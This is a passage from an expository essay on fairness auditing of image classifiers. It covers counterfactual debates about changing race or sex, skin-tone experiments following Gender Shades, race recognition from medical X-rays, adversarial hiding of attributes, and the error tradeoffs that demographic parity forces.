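Labelling a large dataset by hand is tedious, so auditors often use a second classifier to guess each person's race. The most common choice is FairFace. Fournier-Montgieux and colleagues tested it with four categories (Asian, Black, Indian and White), and it matched the reference labels for 88 percent of faces in two datasets and 82 percent in a third. They did better by training only a small classifier on top of an existing face recognition network. One version reached about 95 percent on the first two datasets and 92.5 percent on the third.

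They also worked out how wrong labels distort an audit. Let π_a be the share of people who belong to group a, c_ag the chance that a member of group a gets the label g, and p_a the rate at which the audited system succeeds on group a. With enough data, the success rate that the auditor measures for label g is

m_g = Σ_a π_a c_ag p_a / Σ_a π_a c_ag.

The error rate measured for a group is an average over everyone given that group's label, rightly or wrongly. Suppose two groups are the same size, the system's true error rates for them are 2 and 10 percent, and 88 percent of each group get the right group label. The auditor will measure error rates of about 3 and 9 percent. The gap shrinks from 8 percentage points to about 6, so the system looks fairer than it is.

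The derivation assumes that, within a group, errors in the labels are unrelated to errors by the audited system. That is doubtful for faces, since bad lighting can cause both the labeling program and the audited system to misjudge the same image. If it does, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

Calling a classifier "95 percent accurate" also assumes that one of the four categories is correct for every face. The people who curated the datasets chose the reference labels, and they had to put someone with one black and one white parent into one of those categories. Better software can match their choices more closely, but that doesn't show whether the categories were right.

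### Can anyone change only a person's sex?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that much fairness research rests on a mistake about what groups are. They criticize the use of causal diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A standard example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, where 44 percent of male applicants and 35 percent of female applicants were admitted. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. The usual diagram has one arrow directly from sex to admission and another path through choice of department. To isolate the direct effect, an analyst holds the department fixed and asks what would happen if the same application said "male" instead of "female". The equation f(x) = f(x′) has the same form, except that the rest of the photograph is held fixed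 instead of the department.

The argument starts from modularity, the condition that each arrow in the diagram represents a separate mechanism, which someone could in principle alter without affecting the others. Sex must therefore be a trait that exists apart from its effects and stays the same even after an analyst cuts its links to career goals and choice of department.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that sex, as a social category, is like this. They compare it with Catholicism. Sunday Mass and belief in the resurrection, they argue, are part of what Catholicism is, as two hydrogen atoms are part of a water molecule, rather than causes or effects of it. If every Catholic began attending a synagogue on Saturdays instead, a modular diagram would imply that Catholicism itself was unchanged. In the same way, they argue, part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society is that more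 men than women apply to study mathematics and that people associate the subject with men.

An analyst who changes sex while holding these other features fixed has therefore not isolated the effect of sex. The features were part of the category, so changing their relation to it changes what the category means, and it is unclear what changing "only the sex" would involve.

Suppose an editor wants to change only the sex of a long-haired woman in a portrait. Squaring the jaw and keeping the hair produces a man with long hair, whom many viewers will find less typical than the original woman. Cutting the hair as well makes him more typical but changes a second feature. If long hair is part of what "woman" means to viewers, neither picture shows the same person with only the sex changed.

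Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that changing a single individual is easy, since many Catholics, for example, skip Mass. But they object to drawing conclusions about the whole category from such changes. This objection doesn't rule out testing a classifier by editing one portrait, because a trained network's weights are fixed and the edit doesn't alter what long hair means to people. If the score changes, the classifier has responded to the edit, though their argument is a good reason not to call that response "the effect of sex".

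### Which other world?

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, raise a related problem about statements such as "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan." On a standard account, we evaluate such a statement by imagining the world most similar to ours in which Nora isn't Latina, but "similar" is vague. In one such world, Nora's photograph is the same except for paler skin. In another, she has different parents, went to a different school and wears her hair differently. A classifier's decision might stay the same in the first world and change in the second, and the philosophical rules for ranking worlds, such as avoiding big violations of the laws of nature, don't determine which world is closer to ours.

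Kasirzadeh and Smart also ask which theory of race would allow such a change. On a biological view, race is a set of inherited physical features, and one could imagine changing those features and nothing else. Kasirzadeh and Smart reject this view as scientifically outdated. Racial sceptics hold that races do not exist, which leaves nothing to change. Social constructivists hold that history and power created racial categories, and that the concept is worth keeping to fight injustice. According to Kasirzadeh and Smart, race in this sense arguably can't be varied apart from that purpose.

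Their dismissal of constructivism is too quick. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) discusses Kohler-Hausmann's imaginary society, where Royals wear purple capes and everyone else steps off the pavement for them. Royalty there is entirely a social construct, but a researcher could still learn something about how people treat Royals by putting a cape on a commoner and watching whether others step aside. The experiment isn't meant to explain why Royals have their status or show whether the custom is wrong.

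Kasirzadeh and Smart's practical advice is easier to accept. They ask designers to state which theory of race they are assuming, what they hold fixed and why. Anyone who edits a face in an image has already decided what to hold fixed, at least implicitly.

### Changing signs instead of membership

A tester can avoid these objections by describing the edit to the picture instead of claiming to change anyone's race or sex. For example, the tester can report how the score changes when the skin is 10 units lighter in L* or the hair is shorter. Denton and colleagues took a similar approach with their smile classifier when they declined to manipulate CelebA's Male label. The results are narrower than a claim about sex, but other people can check what changed.

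Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, proposed studying perceptions of traits instead of the traits themselves. One advantage is that a perception happens at a particular moment. When a juror first sees a defendant, for example, the defendant's schooling and record are already settled, so the researcher can hold them fixed and doesn't have to imagine the defendant living a whole life as a member of another race.

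Audit studies fit this approach fairly well. In a well-known 2004 study, Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned stereotypically black or white names to résumés, sent them to employers, and compared callback rates. Weinberger argues that the experiment changed a signal of race, which was informative only because employers treated it as reliable. The researchers had surveyed people about the names beforehand and left out Maurice and Jerome, which were disproportionately African American names, because respondents did not perceive them that way. A tester who edits faces can run the same check by asking viewers how they would describe the person in each version.

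Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that perceiving someone's race changes how people perceive everything else about that person. Suppose a prosecutor reviews the files of a black suspect and a white suspect, both arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely black part of Brooklyn. The location is the same, but the prosecutor may find the white suspect's presence there surprising and the black suspect's expected. A researcher who matches the files on location has then made them differ in how surprising that location is. The researcher therefore has to decide, on moral grounds, which similarities entitle two people to equal treatment.

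This argument is persuasive about prosecutors, who have to interpret a person's conduct. It is less troubling for smile detection, where the moral question is easy. Two people with the same expression should get the same label, whatever associations their faces carry. The test is meant to find networks that give the same mouth a lower score on a darker face.

Another reply comes from Sen and Wasow (2016), who argue in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* that researchers can separate race into elements and study the effects of some of them, for instance by exposing people to a racial cue. The elements include skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status, according to a Vox passage quoted in Wasow (2015), *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox*. A portrait shows skin colour and perhaps hints at socioeconomic status through clothing, so even a perfect image test covers only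 some of the elements. Weinberger objects that the account offers no way to tell which elements belong in the bundle or how they are related. The name on a résumé, for example, looks more like evidence of race than a part of it.

How well each of these replies works depends on how many signs have to be changed. On a résumé, one line may carry nearly all the racial information. At the other extreme, Weinberger describes a play that restaged a 2016 US presidential debate with a man in Hillary Clinton's role and a woman in Donald Trump's, copying their words and gestures. Many in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had the original, and wondered why he smiled so much. That doesn't prove that gender had made no difference, because people interpret a man's smile differently from a woman's. A fairer version might have had him smile less, but it is hard to say where the changes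 should stop. Weinberger concludes that the causal question has no clear meaning when there is no clear limit to what should be changed.

Skin tone in a portrait is closer to the résumé example, since an editor can change it and leave the rest of the face nearly the same, while apparent sex is closer to the debate example. *Causal Agnosticism About Race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, because the conditions for inferring causes are often not met for race. A tester who reports only how a classifier responds to visible features can withhold that judgement and still find faults in the classifier.

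### Earlobes and eyebrows

Testing visible features raises the new problem of how to choose them. In their 2020 paper, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine an admissions officer who rejects applicants with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. The practice is irrational and unkind, and it may well be wrong, but it lacks what makes sex discrimination distinctively wrong, because attached earlobes have no social meaning. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, the same rejection would become discriminatory. Someone who regards skin tone as just another facial feature cannot explain why reacting to it is worse than reacting to earlobes.

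In *Component-Based Fairness in Face Attribute Classification with Bayesian Network-informed Meta Learning*, Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) extend fairness to facial features in general by treating people with different noses, lips or eyebrows as separate groups. For each feature, they apply the half of equalized odds that concerns people who have the target attribute, such as a smile. They measure how much the detection rate for that attribute differs between groups, then average these gaps across features. They report that training a classifier to reduce the gaps can also make it fairer between demographic groups, which is plausible because facial features are correlated with one another and with sex.

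An engineer has good reason to fix a smile detector that fails on arched eyebrows, and people with arched eyebrows would welcome the fix. But Liu and colleagues defend their approach partly by warning that marginalised groups may be misidentified more often, and that reason depends on which features mark a marginalised group. Nose and lip shape have long served as racial markers, but earlobes have not.

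Hu and Kohler-Hausmann are right that facts about pixels can't determine which attributes are sensitive. We can measure whether a score changes with skin tone without a theory of race, but choosing skin tone for the test and calling a failure discrimination requires at least some account of what skin tone means in the society where people will use the classifier.

### *Gender Shades* and the cause of the gap

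The difference between an attribute and the features that accompany it became a practical question after *Gender Shades* (2018), a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru that greatly influenced later audits. They tested three commercial gender classifiers on portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, sorted by Fitzpatrick skin type. In spring 2017, the classifiers misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men.

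*Gender Shades* showed that the classifiers failed one group far more often than the others, but it could not show that skin tone was the cause. The darker-skinned politicians were mostly of African descent and the lighter-skinned ones mostly European, so the groups could also differ in face shape, hairstyle, makeup and clothing.

Muthukumar (2019), in *Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, tried to separate the effect of skin color from that of other features in the image. The study used 1,204 similar portraits and an open-source classifier called DEX, which gives each face a score from 0 for female to 1 for male. DEX correctly classified 99.5 percent of the men in both the light-skinned and dark-skinned groups, 96.7 percent of the light-skinned women and 78.0 percent of the dark-skinned women.

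Skin colour in these portraits varied almost entirely in brightness, so Muthukumar changed only brightness. One method found the most common brightness among a face's skin pixels and shifted it by a constant. The other, called optimal transport, matched the whole distribution of skin brightness to that of a target face while changing the picture as little as possible. Its results looked more realistic, but each image took up to a minute.

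Lightening changed the score by no more than 0.1 for 81 percent of the dark-skinned women with the first method and 70 percent with the second. The average shift was slightly towards "female", and statistical tests suggested it was not just chance. For light-skinned women whose skin Muthukumar darkened, the average shift was indistinguishable from zero. Muthukumar concluded that skin type by itself has a minimal effect and that correlated features probably explain the disparity.

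"Minimal" is a little strong. Judging by the accuracy figure, DEX misclassified 39 of the 177 dark-skinned women in the experiment. Lightening corrected 8 of these errors with one method and 10 with the other, roughly a fifth to a quarter. Even if lightening caused no new errors, accuracy would have risen only to about 83 percent, far below the 96.7 percent for light-skinned women. Brightness therefore seems to explain a minority of the gap in this classifier. The rest may well come from hair, makeup or face shape, but Muthukumar did not vary those. The experiment also left out 35 dark-skinned women whose faces the detection software had missed. The software missed 16.5 percent of dark-skinned women and 8.4 percent of light-skinned women, a disparity that might have a different cause.

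Later evidence suggests that skin tone does matter somewhat. Thong and colleagues edited the skin color of faces in CelebAMask-HQ and tested four gender classifiers, all released after *Gender Shades*. They followed Balakrishnan and colleagues, who had generated matched faces that differed in one attribute at a time. Lighter skin made every classifier more likely to label a man as a woman. The accuracy of Amazon's classifier on men fell from 94.8 to 90.7 percent with lighter skin and rose to 97.7 percent with darker skin. Its accuracy on women fell only from 99.7 to 98.8 percent with darker skin. Changes in hue had little effect on gender labels.

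The results of the two experiments agree more than their conclusions suggest. In both, lighter skin moved the output towards "female", and the effect on women was much smaller than the gaps in *Gender Shades*. Some of the effect that Thong and colleagues measured may not come from skin. They acknowledge that their image generator handles correlated features poorly and sometimes alters the background or a person's gaze. If it also added a little makeup when it lightened a face, the classifiers might have been responding to the makeup.

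Muthukumar initially hoped to build a classifier whose output didn't depend on skin type and which would therefore be equally accurate for everyone. The output of DEX, an existing classifier, already barely depended on skin type, but it still misclassified more than one in five dark-skinned women.

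## Why the attribute cannot simply be removed from the picture

Like most image classifiers, DEX received only pixels, with no label for a person's skin type. Withholding the label does not guarantee fairness, because a network can compute the attribute from the pixels and then use the result.

### Reconstructing a withheld attribute

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, made the point with a short argument. Let s be a person's sex, and suppose that some function g computes it from the image, so that s = g(x). Now take any rule f(x, s) that treats women and men differently. The rule

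f̃(x) = f(x, g(x))

has the image as its only input and gives exactly the same outputs as f. For example, f might label a woman "smiling" if her mouth scores at least 0.4 and a man only if his scores at least 0.6. A program that receives just the photograph can do the same by working out the person's sex from the hair and jaw before it applies a cutoff. Lipton and colleagues considered f̃ "no less legally suspect" than f.

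Lipton and colleagues conceded that such perfect redundancy is unlikely. When g is only roughly right, it makes mistakes about people who look untypical of their group. They simulated 2,000 job applicants whose past employers had hired purely on experience. The women had 5 years of experience on average and the men 11. They then trained a classifier to hire both sexes at nearly equal rates without giving it anyone's sex. It did so by favouring long hair, which had nothing to do with the job. Some long-haired men benefited, while some short-haired women lost jobs they would have got without the parity requirement. Lipton and colleagues also proved that openly using a separate cutoff for each sex achieves the same hiring rates at least as accurately.

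The image classifiers that Lohaus and colleagues trained for demographic parity also reconstructed the attribute, and their last-layer representations separated people by it.

### How much of a photograph reveals gender

How far the argument applies to photographs depends on how good g can be. Researchers usually measure this by the AUC, the "area under the curve" that plots a program's correct detections against its false alarms as its cutoff moves. The AUC equals the chance that the program gives a higher score to a random member of one group than to a random member of the other. Suppose a program scores three pictures of women 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4 for "female", and two pictures of men 0.6 and 0.2. The woman's score is higher in five of the six possible pairings of a woman's picture with a man's, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 83 percent. Random scores give 50 percent and perfect separation gives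 100.

In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) used this measure on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, with gender labels taken from human-written captions. About 69 percent of the pictures were labeled "male", so a program that always answered "male" would be right about 69 percent of the time, but its AUC would be only 50 percent. The researchers removed different parts of the pictures and, each time, trained and tested a classifier on what was left.

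| What the classifier received | AUC on COCO (percent) |
|---|---|
| The whole picture | 93.4 |
| The person on a black background | 92.7 |
| The background, with the person's exact shape masked | 79.6 |
| A white silhouette of the person on black | 74.8 |
| The background, with a rectangle covering the person | 70.8 |
| The positions of 17 points on the body | 64.8 |
| A white rectangle in place of the person, on black | 58.0 |
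| The picture's average red, green and blue values | 58.0 |

A classifier given only the three numbers for a picture's average colour still predicted the gender label better than chance. Meister and colleagues suggest that this is because many of the men were on grassy sports fields, while many of the women were in close-up. The people labelled female also filled more of the frame, 18 percent on average against 13 percent for those labelled male. A classifier given a list of which of COCO's 80 object types appeared in a picture reached an AUC of 75.4 percent. Skateboards, ties and snowboards were associated with men, and hair driers, handbags and teddy bears with women.

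An AUC of 58 percent is only slightly better than chance, so a smile classifier inferring sex from average colour is little cause for concern. The 70.8 percent reached with the person covered is more serious, because covering or blurring people is a common way to hide their gender. Part of that signal seems to be specific to COCO, because a classifier trained on covered pictures from another collection, OpenImages, reached only 57.9 percent on COCO's covered pictures.

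Meister and colleagues also examined an adversarial method, which trains one network to delete the pixels that another network uses to recognise gender. Of the pixels it deleted, 76.8 percent were in the background and 23.2 percent were on the person. People usually fill less than a fifth of the frame, so deleting pixels at random would have taken an even larger share from the background. But the method still deleted about a fifth of the background, including any objects there.

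### Reading race from X-rays

A chest X-ray shows almost no skin, hair or clothing, and radiologists generally can't tell a patient's race from one. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to do it in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022). The networks predicted patients' self-reported race with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms.

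The researchers looked for an explanation and mostly failed to find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 55 percent, and a combination of age, sex, disease and body build reached about 65 percent. The networks still recognised race after the images had been filtered until the team's radiologists could not identify them as X-rays. In most cases, a ninth of the image worked almost as well as the whole. Gichoya and colleagues concluded that making medical software "colorblind" by removing racial information could be impossible. In *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023) recognised race from counts of how many pixels had each shade of grey, with no anatomy, much as Meister and colleagues had done with average colour.

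Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022), in *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, proposed that networks recognise race through confounders, other characteristics that happen to differ between racial groups. They trained a network on ultrasound videos of the heart, and it barely recognised race when White and non-White patients in the training data had the same mix of sexes. When they skewed the data until nearly all the White patients were men and nearly all the others were women, its AUC for race rose towards 85 percent, about the same as its AUC for sex. Patients' other illnesses, without any video, predicted whether they were White with an AUC of 62 percent.

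The experiment shows that a network will use a confounder if the training data contain one. It doesn't show that confounders explain the X-ray results, because race was hard to recognise from the ultrasound videos in the first place. In *Not So Black and White*, Bachina, Garin and colleagues (2023) tried a similar experiment on chest X-rays. Changing the mix of sexes in the test set lowered the AUC for race from about 93 to 87 percent, and changing the mix of ages lowered it to about 85. They took this as support for the confounder explanation, but a network that still scores about 85 percent must rely largely on something other than age and sex.

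Some of what lets networks recognise race may come from how hospitals take the images. Sutariya and Petersen (2026), in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, cite evidence that the patient's position relative to the X-ray machine contributes a great deal. *RadDiff* (2026), which compared X-rays of White and Asian patients, also attributes race recognition largely to non-biological confounders. In heart MRI, *An investigation into the causes of race bias* found that networks recognised race mainly from fat under the skin and image artefacts, and less from the heart itself. Race can also be predicted without images. *Bias in vital signs?* distinguished Black from White patients by their vital signs alone, with an AUC of 74 percent, or 78 percent when the patients were matched exactly on age.

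### Encoding an attribute and using it

A network that can recognise race does not necessarily use it in a diagnosis. To test whether one did, Gichoya and some of the same colleagues had taken a network trained to detect disease, frozen its weights and trained only a new final layer to recognise race. The new layer succeeded, and they inferred that the network had probably learned racial cues and was using them in its decisions.

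Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) showed in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* why a diagnosis doesn't necessarily use race just because the model's representation encodes it. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, r₁ and r₂, and the disease score is 3r₁ + 0r₂. If r₂ differs between racial groups, a new final layer can recognise race from it, even though r₂ has no effect on the disease score.

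Glocker and colleagues then repeated the test on a network trained on ordinary photographs instead of X-rays. Race could be predicted from its representation with AUCs of 77 to 79 percent, close to the 78 to 80 percent for a network trained to detect disease. Even a network with random weights gave AUCs of 67 to 75 percent. Being able to predict race from a network's representation therefore shows little about what the network learned from diagnosing patients. The researchers found no strong evidence that their disease networks used race, though they warned that their methods could miss weak effects. The networks were also worse at detecting fluid around the lungs in Black patients in one of the two datasets, even after the researchers corrected for differences in age and disease prevalence.

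Researchers have since measured more directly whether a model uses an attribute, by removing the attribute from the model's representation and checking whether diagnosis gets worse. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* for 24 patient characteristics and six foundation models, large general-purpose networks whose representations other developers reuse. They estimated how each number in the representation varied with a characteristic, subtracted that variation and retrained the final layer.

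| Characteristic | AUC for recognising it (percent) | Average loss of diagnostic AUC after removal (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 94.2 | less than 0.1 |
| Race (Black or White) | 83 | 0.15 |
| Heart failure | 77.4 | 1.8 |

How easily a model could recognise a characteristic was a poor predictor of how much the diagnosis depended on it. The strength of the characteristic's correlation with the disease in the patients' records was a much better predictor, explaining about half of the variation. Removing race narrowed the gap in diagnostic AUC between the best- and worst-served racial groups only from 7.1 to 7.0 points.

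That gap partly reflects chance, since the best of four groups will always score above the worst in a finite sample. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, allowed for this and found no significant racial difference in AUC within either of two hospitals for any of 117 chest X-ray models. But the groups differed in false alarms when a model applied one cutoff to everyone. In one hospital, the difference was significant for 107 models, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease. They found the same pattern in a network with random weights, so unequal errors alone can't show that a network learned to use race during training.

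Kim and colleagues removed only what a linear formula can capture. A small neural network could still recognise sex from the altered representation with an AUC of 97 percent and race with 91 percent, so a more flexible diagnostic layer might still use this information. MIT researchers had shown that diagnostic models can accurately predict race (*Study reveals why AI models that analyze medical images can be biased*, 2024), and they later found that the models best at recognising demographics also had the largest fairness gaps (MIT News, 2024). Some third factor could explain this correlation between models. *Drop the shortcuts* goes further and concludes that networks can exploit demographic features when they label medical images, and that disguising those features improves fairness.

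There is fairly strong evidence that models use age to detect disease. Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, removed age and sex from the representations of six foundation models, and disease detection got worse in all 12 combinations of model and task. The models might have been using old age as a sign of disease, or the disease might look like ageing, as glaucoma does in the optic disc, so that removing age also removes some of the information about disease. To tell these explanations apart, Sharma paired each sick patient with a healthy one of similar age and, where there were enough patients, the same sex. Age and sex then no longer helped to distinguish sick patients from healthy ones, but any resemblance between disease and ageing remained. In the matched patients, removing age and sex lowered AUC by no more than 0.5 points, the smallest loss the test could reliably detect. Before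 matching, it had lowered AUC by as much as 9 points on one glaucoma dataset. The models had therefore been using age itself, and in some tasks sex as well.

### Four kinds of correlated feature

Matching also gives a rough test for any suspicious feature, which is to check whether it still helps predict the label among people who share the attribute. Suppose that in the evenly split collection, where 60 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men are smiling, 70 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men have long hair. If hair length is unrelated to smiling within either sex, 57.5 percent of the long-haired people will be smiling, compared with 45 percent of the rest. This difference arises only because hair length is correlated with sex. Among the women alone, 60 percent are smiling whether or not they have long hair.

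A feature that passes the test may still be unfair to use, because fairness also depends on how the feature came to be correlated with the attribute.

Some image features make up the sensitive attribute itself. In a portrait, the lightness of the skin is the skin tone that the picture shows. A smile classifier may use skin lightness to find where the lips end and the cheek begins, but it should never count pale skin as evidence of a smile. A dermatology model needs skin lightness to interpret a rash.

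A sensitive attribute can cause other features in an image. Male hormones cause beards, and age contributes to enlarged hearts. A model that checks X-rays for enlarged hearts should report one in an 80-year-old even if age is the cause, because the doctor wants to know about the enlargement. A beard may hide part of a smile, but it isn't evidence that a man is not smiling, so a smile classifier shouldn't lower his score for it. Counterfactual fairness is stricter about these features because they would change if the attribute did. People disagree about which features the attribute causes. On Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view, long hair is part of what "woman" means in our society, not an effect of being one. On either view, long hair shouldn't affect a smile classifier's score.

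Some features are correlated with a sensitive attribute through something else, such as a disease. In the hospital data of Duffy and colleagues, heart failure appeared in 53 percent of the records for Black patients and 43.5 percent of those for White patients. They attribute such differences partly to social conditions and structural racism. A fair model may use the visible signs of heart failure to diagnose it in anyone, and ignoring those signs would harm Black patients. But the model shouldn't use them to infer a patient's race and then adjust an unrelated diagnosis.

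Some links between a sensitive attribute and a diagnosis are accidents of how the data was collected. In PAPILA, the glaucoma dataset with the 9-point loss, the healthy people were younger than the patients. Glaucoma does become more common with age, but a model trained on PAPILA will learn whatever age difference its collectors created. A fair model should not use such a link, and there is no accuracy reason to use it either, because it may disappear at the next hospital. Ordinary testing can miss the problem. When Sharma trained a model further on PAPILA, its AUC stayed the same, but its glaucoma scores for healthy eyes followed age nearly twice as closely.

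A single feature can belong to more than one of these. Grass in a photograph may reflect who plays sport, who gets photographed playing it, or which pictures COCO's collectors chose, and we can't tell which from the pixels.

### When the answer goes with the attribute

Deleting part of a picture sometimes does little harm to a classifier's performance. Sutariya and Petersen cropped chest X-rays to a box around the lungs before training a network to detect disease. On X-rays from another hospital, the AUC for recognising race from the network's representation fell from 62.3 to 59.3 percent, while the AUC for disease fell only from 74.2 to 73.8 percent. Blacking out everything except the lungs and a margin around them lowered the AUC for race further, to 56.6 percent, but also lowered the AUC for disease to 69.6 percent. On X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, neither method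 made much difference to race recognition.

Some tasks require information that also gives clues to gender. Suppose a program has to list the objects in a photograph, which is one of COCO's main uses, and ties appear in 10 percent of the pictures of men and 1 percent of the pictures of women. If there are equal numbers of each, a picture with a tie shows a man 10 times out of 11. Removing every clue to gender therefore means removing the tie, and then the program can't list it. Removing gender from the program's representation instead of the picture has the same problem, because a representation that records the tie also reveals something about gender.

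Meister and colleagues recommend that developers compare a vision program's performance across groups instead of trying to make it blind to gender. For instance, a developer could check that the program finds a tie as reliably on a woman as on a man. Because this standard concerns errors, the program can meet it without the tie being removed from the image.

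## Hiding the attribute from the model's representation

Developers who compare error rates across groups, as Meister and colleagues recommend, can leave gender in a classifier's representation. On a stricter reading of irrelevance, an attribute that should not matter should not be readable from the representation at all. The classifier's final layer computes the label from the representation alone, so if nobody can tell a person's gender from the representation, the final layer can't use it.

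### Training against an adversary

The best-known way to hide an attribute is adversarial training. An encoder turns the picture into a representation, and a task layer computes the label from it. A separate small network, the adversary, learns to recover the attribute from the same representation. Training goes as follows:

1. Train the encoder and the task layer on labelled pictures in the ordinary way.
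2. Freeze the encoder and train the adversary to predict each person's sex from the representation.
3. Freeze the adversary, and adjust the encoder and the task layer to lower the sum L_task + λL_adv. Here L_task is the usual penalty for wrong labels, L_adv is a penalty for representations that let the adversary tell the sexes apart, and λ sets how much the second penalty counts.
4. Train the adversary again on the changed representations, then return to step 3.

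*PASS* (Dhar, Gleason and colleagues, 2021) applies this method to face recognition networks, which tell people apart. For two groups, its L_adv is −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p), where p is the adversary's probability that the face is female. The penalty is lowest, at 0.69, when p is 0.5 and the adversary is only guessing. It rises to 1.20 when p is 0.9 or 0.1.

The encoder can get around step 4 by moving gender information to another part of the representation, then moving it back once the adversary has adapted. Dhar and colleagues therefore used several adversaries and retrained only one per round, so that the others could still detect gender in its old place. To test the result, they trained a new classifier, called a probe, on the frozen representation. Before any hiding, the probe identified gender correctly for 82.1 percent of faces. Retraining all the adversaries at once lowered this only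 to 81.8 percent, while retraining one at a time lowered it to 73.7 percent. Hiding skin tone as well lowered it to 68.4 percent, still far above the 50 percent expected from guessing.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues found in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (2026) that adversarial training hid even less in chest X-rays. They tried eight adversary strengths, and probes could still recover patients' sex with an AUC of about 95 percent, compared with 98 percent after ordinary training. Even so, the networks' error rates differed fairly little between the sexes, so good fairness scores don't prove that training has hidden the attribute.

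A failed probe doesn't prove that the attribute is gone either. In one of their exploratory tests, linear probes did little better than chance at recovering sex, but more flexible ones recovered it with an AUC of 83 to 90.5 percent. *ShortKit-ML*, a toolkit for finding shortcuts in medical image representations, likewise cites evidence that a bias can persist after developers tried to remove its direction from the representation.

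### Two kinds of invariance

*Are demographically invariant models and representations in medical imaging fair?* (Petersen, Ferrante and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two kinds of representation invariance. Let Z be the representation, A the group and Y the true label. Marginal representation invariance requires Z to have the same distribution in every group (Z ⊥ A). Class-conditional representation invariance requires this only among people with the same true label (Z ⊥ A | Y).

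Suppose a perfect smile detector represents each image as a single number, 1 for a smile and 0 for no smile. In a collection with equal numbers of women and men, 60 percent of the women and 40 percent of the men are smiling. Anyone who guesses "woman" for every 1 and "man" for every 0 will be right 60 percent of the time, so the detector fails marginal invariance. But people with the same true label all get the same number, so within each label the number reveals nothing about sex, and the detector satisfies class-conditional invariance.

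Each kind of invariance implies one of the group criteria. Let S be the set of representations that the final layer labels "smiling". If the final layer and its threshold are the same for everyone, the share of a group that gets this label is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Z in S | A = a).

Under marginal invariance, P(Z in S | A = a) is the same for every group, which is demographic parity. Under class-conditional invariance, P(Z in S | Y = y, A = a) is the same for every group, which is equalized odds.

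Parity does not imply invariance, because parity requires only one particular set S to be equally common in every group, whereas invariance requires this of every possible set. The stricter condition is useful if other people will build their own classifiers on the representation. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) shows that the harder it is to predict the group from the representation, the smaller the parity gap can be for any decision based on it. This is because any such decision can be used to guess the group. Suppose a classifier labels 63 percent of women and 42 percent of men "smiling". Guessing "woman" for everyone labeled "smiling" and "man" for everyone else is then right for 63 percent of the women and 58 percent of the men, or 60.5 percent on average. This average exceeds 50 percent by half the parity gap. So if no guess based on the representation can average more than 55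 percent, no decision based on it can have a parity gap above 10 points.

### The error that parity requires

Suppose a disease affects 10 percent of younger patients and 30 percent of older ones, and a classifier flags the same share r of each group, as demographic parity requires. If r is more than a group's prevalence, the surplus flags must be false alarms. If r is less, the classifier must miss some of the ill. A group with prevalence q therefore has an error rate of at least |r − q|, and the two error rates add up to at least

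|r − 0.10| + |r − 0.30| ≥ 0.20.

Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* that, under demographic parity, a classifier's error rates on any two groups must sum to at least the difference in prevalence between them. If 100 of 1,000 younger patients and 300 of 1,000 older patients are ill, a classifier that flags 200 in each group must wrongly flag at least 100 younger patients and miss at least 100 ill older patients. One that flags 100 in each group could be perfect for the younger patients but would miss at least 200 ill older patients. A perfect classifier would violate parity because it would flag 100 younger patients and 300 older ones.

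A better network or a larger dataset can't avoid this, because the proof doesn't depend on how the classifier works. The error can also be hard to see in overall accuracy. If older patients make up a tenth of the hospital's patients and have an error rate of 20 percent, while younger patients have none, the overall error rate is only 2 percent. Accepting approximate parity lowers the minimum total error by the size of the gap allowed. With a parity gap of 5 points, the two groups' error rates must sum to at least 15.

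The bound is zero when the groups have the same prevalence. Zhao and Gordon also proved that an invariant representation helps bring the groups' error rates close together if the best decision rules for the groups are similar. When prevalences differ, the class-conditional version is a better option for developers who want to hide the attribute. As *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out, criteria that compare error rates don't rule out a perfect classifier.

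### Calibration, severity and a change of hospital

Petersen and colleagues argued that neither kind of invariance is necessary or sufficient for fairness in medical imaging. Suppose that, at every age, a disease causes a shadow on the X-rays of 80 percent of the people who have it, and 10 percent of healthy people have the same shadow. A representation that records only the shadow satisfies class-conditional invariance. But if the disease is more common in one age group than another, that representation can't support a risk score that is correct for both.

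| | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, with a shadow | 80 | 240 |
| Healthy, with a shadow | 90 | 70 |
| Risk for a patient with a shadow | 47 percent | 77 percent |
| Ill, without a shadow | 20 | 60 |
| Healthy, without a shadow | 810 | 630 |
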